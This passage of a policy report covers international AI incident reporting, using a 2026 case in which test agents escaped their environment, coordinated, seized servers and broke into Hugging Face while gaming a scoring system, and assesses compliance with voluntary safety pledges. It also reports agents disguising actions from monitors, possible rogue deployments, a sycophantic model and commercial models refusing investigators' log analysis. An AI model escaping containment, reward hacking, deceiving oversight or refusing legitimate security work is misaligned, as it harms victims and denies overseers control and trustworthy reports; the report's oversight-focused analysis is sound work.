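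Existing cybersecurity laws may already require a hospital to report an attack by an AI agent. The report would be much more useful if the form included a question about whether an AI agent might have been responsible, because the authority could then alert the agent's developer. More generally, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could address some of the risks that AI incident reports uncover.

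### Where the comparisons break down

There are too few frontier developers to hide one's identity as easily as NASA can hide a pilot's among hundreds of thousands of others. It would also take longer to collect enough similar events to reveal a pattern. But an authority could know every developer's safety staff personally and call them the same day, whereas NIS2 covers many thousands of organisations.

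AI models are also much easier to copy than aircraft or reactors. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, regulators worldwide grounded the fleet in March 2019. A developer could withdraw a model even faster if it runs only on the developer's own servers. But if someone steals the parameters or the developer publishes them, nobody can withdraw the copies. Unlike viruses, parameters don't need people to carry them, and they can reach another continent in hours. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline may be too long when a theft is still in progress.

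Older regimes can also measure severity in ways that people broadly accept. Crash investigators count deaths, and nuclear engineers measure radiation. AI incidents vary much more, from stolen files to mental illness. Gomez and colleagues tried to score two cases on an existing severity scale, a wave of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm among chatbot users. Neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. The narrow definition of an incident proposed earlier would avoid part of this problem, but officials would still need a way to decide which break-ins to address first.

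Strategic rivalry is the hardest difference to design around, and it has already damaged cooperation in cybersecurity. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to its maintainers. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not promptly told the ministry. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members, which cut them off from some warnings that other teams received.

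The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the nuclear convention during the Cold War, so rivals can agree to notify each other of accidents. But they had left weapons off the list of what countries must report, and a power reactor is easy to tell apart from a warhead. The same AI model can write office software and attack a foreign network, so a government may regard any report about its abilities as a military secret. Nuclear accidents can also be easier to detect from abroad. Fallout revealed the Chernobyl accident to other countries within two days, but a country that suffers a break-in by an AI agent may see only an intruder using stolen passwords, with no sign of which model was responsible or where its developer is.

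## What happens after an incident is reported

Incident management is the whole process of dealing with an incident, from noticing that something has gone wrong to learning from it. For AI incidents it could have seven steps:

| Step | Who acts | What a basic code could require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Developer, customer or victim | Regular checks on what agents have done, with someone always on call |
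| Contain | Whoever runs the model; victims protect their own systems | Stop the agents first, and preserve the logs |
| Notify | Developer | A one-page notice to the authority and to any known victim |
| Assess severity | Authority, using the developer's evidence | A provisional rating on a shared scale |
| Escalate | Authority | Fixed triggers for alerting other states |
| Investigate | Independent investigators, with the developer's help | Access to logs, staff and the model |
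| Publish lessons | Authority and developer | A preliminary public report by a fixed date |

Escalation means passing an incident to a higher level, such as from a company to a state or from one state to others. The steps can overlap. For example, a developer should stop a runaway agent before anyone has rated the incident, and the authority may have to change its rating several times.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

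In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents were trying to cheat on the test when they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

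Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal server, responders discovered that the agents had also taken administrator control of it.

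OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with fixes. But the people leading the response didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

A common procedure might have prevented the attack at any of these points. Under the proposed definition of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report the internet access in May if an agent had reached an outside system, and preparing the notice might have brought the access to the attention of the people in charge. In June, a rule could have required OpenAI to stop the test until someone more senior than the on-call staff cleared it. In July, a rule could have required OpenAI to show, before restarting the tests, that the agents no longer had a way to communicate.

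OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, and most of the attack also took place at weekends. A code should therefore require developers to have someone who can stop a test on call at all times.

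### How the two companies connected their investigations

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI monitoring. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, hired forensic specialists and told law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't know which model was responsible. The company advised users to replace their access tokens.

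On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Two days later an alert revealed more suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster.

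OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

If an authority had been responsible for matching such evidence, it could have asked all frontier developers on 16 July whether they recognised the attacker's accounts and server names. If Hugging Face had already found the relevant evidence, this might have identified OpenAI up to four days earlier, in time to prevent the break-in at OpenAI's research cluster.

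Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack. Commercial AI models refused to read its logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted security teams. Under a code, developers could approve response teams before an emergency, so that victims wouldn't have to ask for access during an attack.

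### Stopping a model

OpenAI took ten days to stop every version of the models it wanted to contain. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down one more version it had since found. It also encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access.

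OpenAI controlled all the machines involved, so the delay suggests that it didn't have a complete list of what was running where. A code could require developers to keep such a list, including experimental versions and derived models. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt a given type of test across the company, and another to end a test automatically if staff don't respond quickly to an alert. The automatic stop would be a good common rule because it would work even if nobody answered an alert at a weekend. False alarms could waste expensive computing time, though, so developers would need a way to pause a test and resume it later.

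A code should also cover restarts. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models in September and resumed it in October with tighter security and no internet access, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. A code could require a developer to explain its fixes to the authority before restarting, but the authority would need a statutory power to refuse permission.

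A developer can withdraw a model from customers quickly if it runs only on the developer's servers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. But withdrawal harms customers who depend on the model, such as a hospital that uses it to process referrals. The developer may instead be able to switch off the model's internet access or restrict its use to vetted users.

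GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but OpenAI kept it on the market. The company found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is a reasonable argument against withdrawing the model, but it relies on OpenAI's own tests. A code could let an independent evaluator repeat such tests while the model stays in service.

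Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because removing the download page doesn't affect existing copies. Hugging Face benefited from having its own copy of GLM-5.2, and an attacker would benefit in the same way. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the attack might have come from an open-weight model, which no developer could have shut down.

For such models, containment has to focus on protecting the targets. An authority could warn likely victims, help them fix the flaws and ask cloud companies to close the attacker's accounts. These measures will become more urgent if OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is right that open models will soon have comparable capabilities.

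### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local.

LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The best argument that it was reportable in California is that the agents' behavior might count as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. After Snow spoke, METR reported that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records it evaluated. But the disguises were small in scale and aimed mainly at fooling the test's scoring system. Under California's law, such deception is also reportable only if it involves a materially higher catastrophic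 risk.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and later asked California for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A developer that did not want to disclose such an attack could have relied on Snow's interpretation.

### The two reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after accepting responsibility, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

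The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their findings still changed the public account. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, which was an understandable explanation so soon after the attack. METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked.

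OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies. The outside investigators therefore did not assess why OpenAI's people failed to act on the warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR said that no undisclosed removal affected its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

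METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. This affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. A public authority with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about this.

METR has since called for developers to track incidents systematically and for independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants those experts to be able to run the models and examine the training data. It had documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

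A code could let the authority choose the investigators and decide what an inquiry covers, including how the developer responded to earlier warnings. Aviation investigators are expected to produce a preliminary report within 30 days, and OpenAI published its report almost as quickly, so a 30-day deadline for preliminary findings seems feasible.

### When to escalate an incident to other countries

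An authority can't alert every government about every incident. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, based partly on a review of the law as of April 2026, for deciding which incidents need attention abroad. An authority would escalate an incident that needs international coordination, send an alert about one that other countries should know of or may need help with, and discard the rest.

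It would immediately escalate some incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, without waiting for proof of harm. It would normally escalate others only if the harm reached level 4, "severe", on a five-level scale and spread across borders. The table applies these criteria to the attack on Hugging Face. The answers are judgements based on the published facts.

| Criterion | What the authority checks | Hugging Face case |
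| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's role | Whether AI was a cause | Yes |
| Scope | Whether existing rules exclude the case, for example because it is military | Not excluded |
| Immediate escalation | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of parameters; loss of developer control | Probably loss of control |
| Pattern | A shared root cause with earlier incidents | Yes, with the events of June and early July |
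| Harm | A recognised type of harm, at level 4 or above | Recognised, but probably below level 4 |
| Spread | Whether containment needs several countries | Unclear: agents used several companies' services |
| Irreversible harm | Permanent damage that affects other countries | None known |
| Near miss | A narrowly avoided incident that reveals a wider weakness | The events of 5 July might qualify |

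The result depends on what counts as loss of control. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked strangers for days without OpenAI's knowledge, which strongly supports escalation. But OpenAI could still stop the tests once it understood what was happening. When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to a coding agent that had publicly targeted a software maintainer on its own initiative, they recommended only an alert. If an authority decided that OpenAI had not lost control, it would probably send an alert here too.

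The criteria would have been more useful before the attack. An authority that knew in early July about the agents' messages, their internet access and their takeover of a server could have warned other developers and popular hosting services. But OpenAI would first have had to bring those facts together. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that a well-designed trigger won't work if nobody has the data needed to apply it.

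The criteria are adapted from existing systems. The triggers that don't require harm resemble the health regulations' list of diseases that countries must always report, while the pattern test follows EU financial rules. Of 27 possible factors, the criteria include those that recurred across several systems and that officials could use with limited information. Intent was left out because officials seldom know it early on. Leaving it out was sensible, since on 16 July nobody at Hugging Face knew whether a criminal had launched the attack.

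Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases and would have escalated five, sent alerts about two and discarded three. One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. An authority might want to send a provisional alert in such a case, because confirmation could come too late.

The criteria also work poorly for gradual harm. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This happens every week in many countries, so an authority would either always escalate it or never do so. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal range for such harm and escalating only unusual increases. That could work once developers agree on how to measure the harm.

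### The US–China channel

On 26 September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the channel a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct channel for alerting each other to "serious" incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The quoted Chinese description doesn't limit the channel to serious incidents, so the two governments may have different thresholds in mind.

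Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, covers their agreement but gives no details about the channel. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency reported that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The White House had not yet published its account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

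They still have to define an incident and decide who will staff each end. Military officers could respond at any hour but might treat every alert as a possible attack. Civilian AI experts would understand the evidence better but might lack the power to make a company stop its model. The staff also need permission to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

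The governments haven't announced what would follow an alert either. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital on 11 July. The American government could not have warned China for at least nine days, because OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. Chinese officials would have seen an unexplained intrusion and might have suspected American intelligence. The channel should therefore let the victim's government ask questions and require the other government to reply within a fixed time, even if only to say it is still checking.

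China would also need a reason to believe an American claim that the attack was an accident, since a government that had ordered it would say the same. The developer's logs could help, but the US would be reluctant to show a rival how its best models work. The two sides could agree in advance on a short list of evidence to exchange, such as the times of the attack, the accounts used and proof that the agents had stopped.

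### Singapore's proposed pilot

On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small incident-reporting pilot at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Finland and Norway had organised the meeting to follow up on their September call. Eleven more countries, including France, had endorsed the call by then, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

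Countries in the pilot would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after seeing what worked. Participation would be voluntary, and small groups of countries from different regions could develop the tools.

Wong also wants to learn from governments and businesses that use AI, including from near misses that no law requires them to report. This would make the pilot less dependent on developers. A hospital in Singapore could report that an agent had tried to delete patient records even if the agent's American developer stayed silent. But users often can't tell why an agent misbehaved, so the pilot would still need developers' help to investigate.

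Wong did not name the pilot's participants, starting date or host. A pilot without the United States could collect useful reports but might struggle to get answers from the companies involved in most of the known cases of 2026. The pilot could begin by having a few countries separately classify the same ten past incidents. If they put the Hugging Face attack in different categories, they would know what to fix before exchanging urgent alerts.

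### Who could host a reporting system

Wong would rather build on existing work than set up an elaborate new organisation. There are several possible hosts:

| Host | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Has definitions, a reporting framework and an incident monitor | China is not a member; not set up for emergencies |
| International network of government AI institutes | Includes experts who test frontier models | China is not a member; access depends on companies and governments |
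| United Nations | Includes both the United States and China; has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue | No emergency service for AI incidents; agreement among 193 states is slow |
| National cyber response teams | Already exchange urgent warnings | Many know little about frontier models; politics can interrupt cooperation |

The OECD is the best choice for setting common categories and compiling statistics, which doesn't require round-the-clock staff. The AI institutes are better suited to investigating why a model misbehaved, though a government can easily obstruct them, as Britain's brief loss of access to new American models showed. The UN could share lessons with countries outside both groups. A new body, which some scientists want, could combine these jobs but would take time to set up.

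A basic code could start by using the national cyber response teams for urgent alerts. Most serious cases in 2026 involved break-ins, and these teams already know whom to call when an attack crosses a border. At every frontier developer, each team would also need a contact with the authority to stop a model.

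## Whether developers keep voluntary promises

A company complies with a voluntary code when it does what it promised. To judge this, an outsider has to ask whether the company published what it said it would, whether the document meets the wording of the promise, and whether the promise changed the company's behavior. Suppose a developer promises to report its models' dangerous capabilities by March. It publishes a report on time but leaves out two tests it had promised to include, and it would have run all the others without the promise. The developer has published a report and partly met the wording, but the promise has not changed its behavior.

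A web search is usually enough to check whether a developer has published what it promised to. Checking whether the published text meets the promise takes judgement, since most of the promises are vague. It is hardest to check whether the company acts as it promised, because outsiders rarely see inside a company and can never see what it would have done without the promise. Nearly all the evidence so far is about what developers have published and how it is worded.

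### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

Signatories of the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, including four that joined after Seoul, and 12 published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as failures. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names only six companies that failed to publish: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It leaves out IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

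The six include all three Chinese signatories, but also France's Mistral AI. By signing the Paris Call, Mistral has made a new promise to disclose capabilities, although as far as these counts show, it has not kept the older one.

Some of the 12 were late or incomplete. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. Most had not met every part of the promise, according to its press release (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). The group named Meta and xAI, both among METR's 12.

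The frameworks themselves commit companies to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Companies could do much better by adopting practices their rivals already use, since a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

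The criteria ask for more than the companies agreed to at Seoul, so a low score does not prove a broken promise. But one of the lowest-scoring areas is close to the Seoul wording. The signatories promised to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" a pause, a commitment that is almost impossible to breach.

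Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they could overrate a company with a well-written framework and underrate one whose conduct is better than its framework. They also checked whether a framework describes a process but didn't assess the quality of that process. All of them work or worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

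They did find one fairly clear breach. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card).

### Scores for the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of compliance with the 2023 promises. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and scores 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in 2024, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of that year. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

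Companies did best on the promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI failed five tests, including the one on reporting its model's limitations, which is half of what a duty to disclose would require.

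Companies scored worst on protecting model parameters from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the scores it reports for individual companies.) Some companies may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the 34% average on inviting outsiders to report flaws, because people must know about a reward before it can encourage them to report anything.

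A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept a promise privately and still scored zero. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, in many cases because they made no audio or image models to watermark. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their 480 decisions, and they blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

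The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Both groups had more than a year to comply before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the promises. If so, some of the 53% reflects what companies were already doing before they signed. The researchers recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did to keep it and whether they changed anything because of it.

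Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two rankings are similar, but the scores are very different. A company can keep most of a vague promise and still lack most of the controls that an airline or a nuclear plant would have. A claim such as "companies keep half their promises" therefore depends heavily on how demanding the promises were.

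OpenAI scored highly but still missed the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. One case does not show that the scores are worthless, and neither study was designed to predict incidents. But researchers cannot learn from a published policy whether someone acts on an alert at a weekend.

### Reports under the Hiroshima code

Of the voluntary texts, only the Hiroshima code has a regular reporting system. The G7 asked the OECD to build it, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members* summarises their complaints, which included repetitive questions, unexplained terms and worries about the confidentiality of their answers. The OECD launched the finished version in February 2025, with 39 questions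 in seven sections.

Twenty-five organisations published reports in the first year. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called this a modest result for an initiative backed by the G7. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first wave, but so did a preparatory school. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many frontier developers comply.

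The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analysed the first 20 reports. According to its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger companies had more advanced evaluations. These are the companies' own descriptions. Each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its report, and the OECD does not endorse a report or certify compliance by listing it (Inside Global Tech, *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices*, 2025).

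Outside reviewers found the reports hard to use as evidence. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read 24 of them, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others for *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process). The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates. Many questions were only about whether an organisation did something, which makes it easy to answer yes without giving details. Some of the large developers, which had the most to report, mainly linked to their own policies.

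Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. This is among the few pieces of evidence that a voluntary promise changed anything at a company. But it is self-reported, and better communication does not necessarily make a model safer.

The OECD tested a simpler version in early 2026 and launched it on 28 May. By then, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September. *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, counts only 31 reports from June to September. Even if all 31 came from organisations that had pledged,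 about 20 others had not yet kept their pledge. They may still do so, since the OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

The new form does make the answers easier to count. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, posted on 1 December, 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight of the 26 report assessing the tools and systems an agent can reach as well as the model itself. Eight is worryingly low, because a misconfigured internet connection led to several of the year's break-ins, though some of the other 18 may make such assessments without mentioning them.

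### Wider indices and inspections from the inside

Two regular indices cover more than any single promise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the 2025 figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because that edition had new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own transparency reports and engaged with the index's researchers, which is easier with a large communications staff.

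The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The grades depend on reviewers' judgement, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, but Stelling and colleagues reached much the same view with a more mechanical method, which makes the finding easier to trust.

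Learning how developers behave requires access inside the companies. For a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge. Outsiders could not have established this from public frameworks. However, the study assessed risk rather than checking individual promises, and it depended on the companies agreeing to give METR access.

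*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for a narrower inspection, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission such reviews. A reviewer could, for example, pick three models at random and ask for proof that each went through every promised test before release. That would settle most questions about wording in a few days, but it would not show what the company would have done without the framework.

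### When a company changes its promise

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The most important change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

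Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on and set the pace, so the pause may leave the world less safe. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its own pause in September.

Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from it. In July the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse part of version 3.0, though it praised the policy as comparatively detailed. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the previous version, had warned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If each developer may continue because another is close behind, standards could fall across the industry without any developer breaking a promise.

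Anthropic is probably right that it would achieve little if it were the only company to stop, but that is a reason to seek a shared rule. The revision also removed one of the few strong promises that other companies could have been asked to match.

It is less clear whether the revision broke the Seoul commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain the change and their reasons, and Anthropic published both the new policy and notes on its changes. But the Seoul promise to stop when risks exceed a company's thresholds has no exception for a close race. Anthropic could answer that it sets its own thresholds and has not crossed an intolerable one. Nobody has the authority to decide which reading is correct.

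xAI's revision is harder to defend. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework came out the following month without those thresholds. There may have been a good technical reason, but without a published explanation an outsider cannot tell a correction from a retreat.

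A company can also act more cautiously than its written policy requires, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview within months of dropping its pledge. A code could reduce the damage from revisions by requiring companies to publish any proposed change, with reasons, a month before it takes effect. The old version could still apply to models already in training, so that no company could change a threshold after seeing a model's test results.

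### What makes companies more likely to comply

A named deadline seems to help get frameworks published. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, released theirs in the days before the Paris summit. But the effect did not last. Twelve companies had frameworks in May 2025, and the number was still 12 when Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment. After the summit, the remaining signatories faced no new deadline and no penalty. There is also no comparison group, so some of the 12 might have published at about the same time without a deadline.

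Standard forms make reports easier to compare, as the OECD's tick-boxes have shown. Whether they attract more reports is less certain. The OECD received 31 in four months with the new form, after 25 in the whole of 2025, but it had also gathered pledges beforehand and made a special effort to recruit small firms. Standard forms also can't ensure that companies answer truthfully, and nobody has shown that the new version changed what companies do.

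Public comparison has a mixed record. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. The index's researchers infer that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. Rankings may therefore get the worst performers to improve without encouraging the best.

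Ranking can also penalise developers for being candid, since one that publishes five alarming test results may look worse than one that publishes none. The organisations that reported under the Hiroshima code strongly objected to ranking for this reason. Their objection is reasonable, though they also have an obvious interest in avoiding a low rank. A code could require a dated public list of the signatories that had filed a complete report, without ranking the results.

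Procurement conditions would give companies a financial reason to comply, because a ministry would buy AI services only from developers that had filed their reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could count a good report in a supplier's favour, but there is no evidence yet on whether this works for AI safety promises. It is plausible, because companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, are consistently more open in the transparency index than those that sell to consumers. Their customers may be demanding the information, although these companies may also have less to lose by sharing it.

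The best evidence that law affects what developers publish is the Future of Life Institute's observation that large developers were releasing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic released a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, but Stelling and colleagues found it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. Legal liability may therefore lead companies to publish on time but promise less in the documents that a court could hold them to.

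California's penalties for breaking a framework or making false statements have applied for less than a year, and there is no good evidence yet on whether they have made companies' statements more accurate. It is also unclear what counts as breaking a framework with many phrases such as "as appropriate".

Privacy law offers a longer record. American companies mostly chose what to promise in their privacy policies, but the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false promise as deception. In 2012 it reached a settlement with Facebook over broken privacy promises. The threat of punishment did not stop Facebook from violating that settlement, and in 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion. The FTC could act only because Facebook's promises were specific enough to prove false.

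## The case for a minimal code and the objections to it

The case for a minimal code is that governments could agree on two modest duties soon, and that stricter rules could follow. It has five premises:

1. The risks of frontier models cross borders.
2. Developers hold information that others need.
3. Wide agreement is now possible only on disclosure and incidents.
4. Those two duties reduce harm by themselves.
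5. A thin agreement does not block a stronger one.

The first two hold up well. The third is too strong as stated, and the last two depend on how governments write the code.

### Risks that cross borders

The Paris signatories call the risks of frontier models "inherently global" in the text on the Élysée website. The break-ins of 2026 support this claim, since an American company's agent opened files on an Australian government portal. CeSIA (2025) argued that only an international agreement, not national efforts, could manage a borderless technology.

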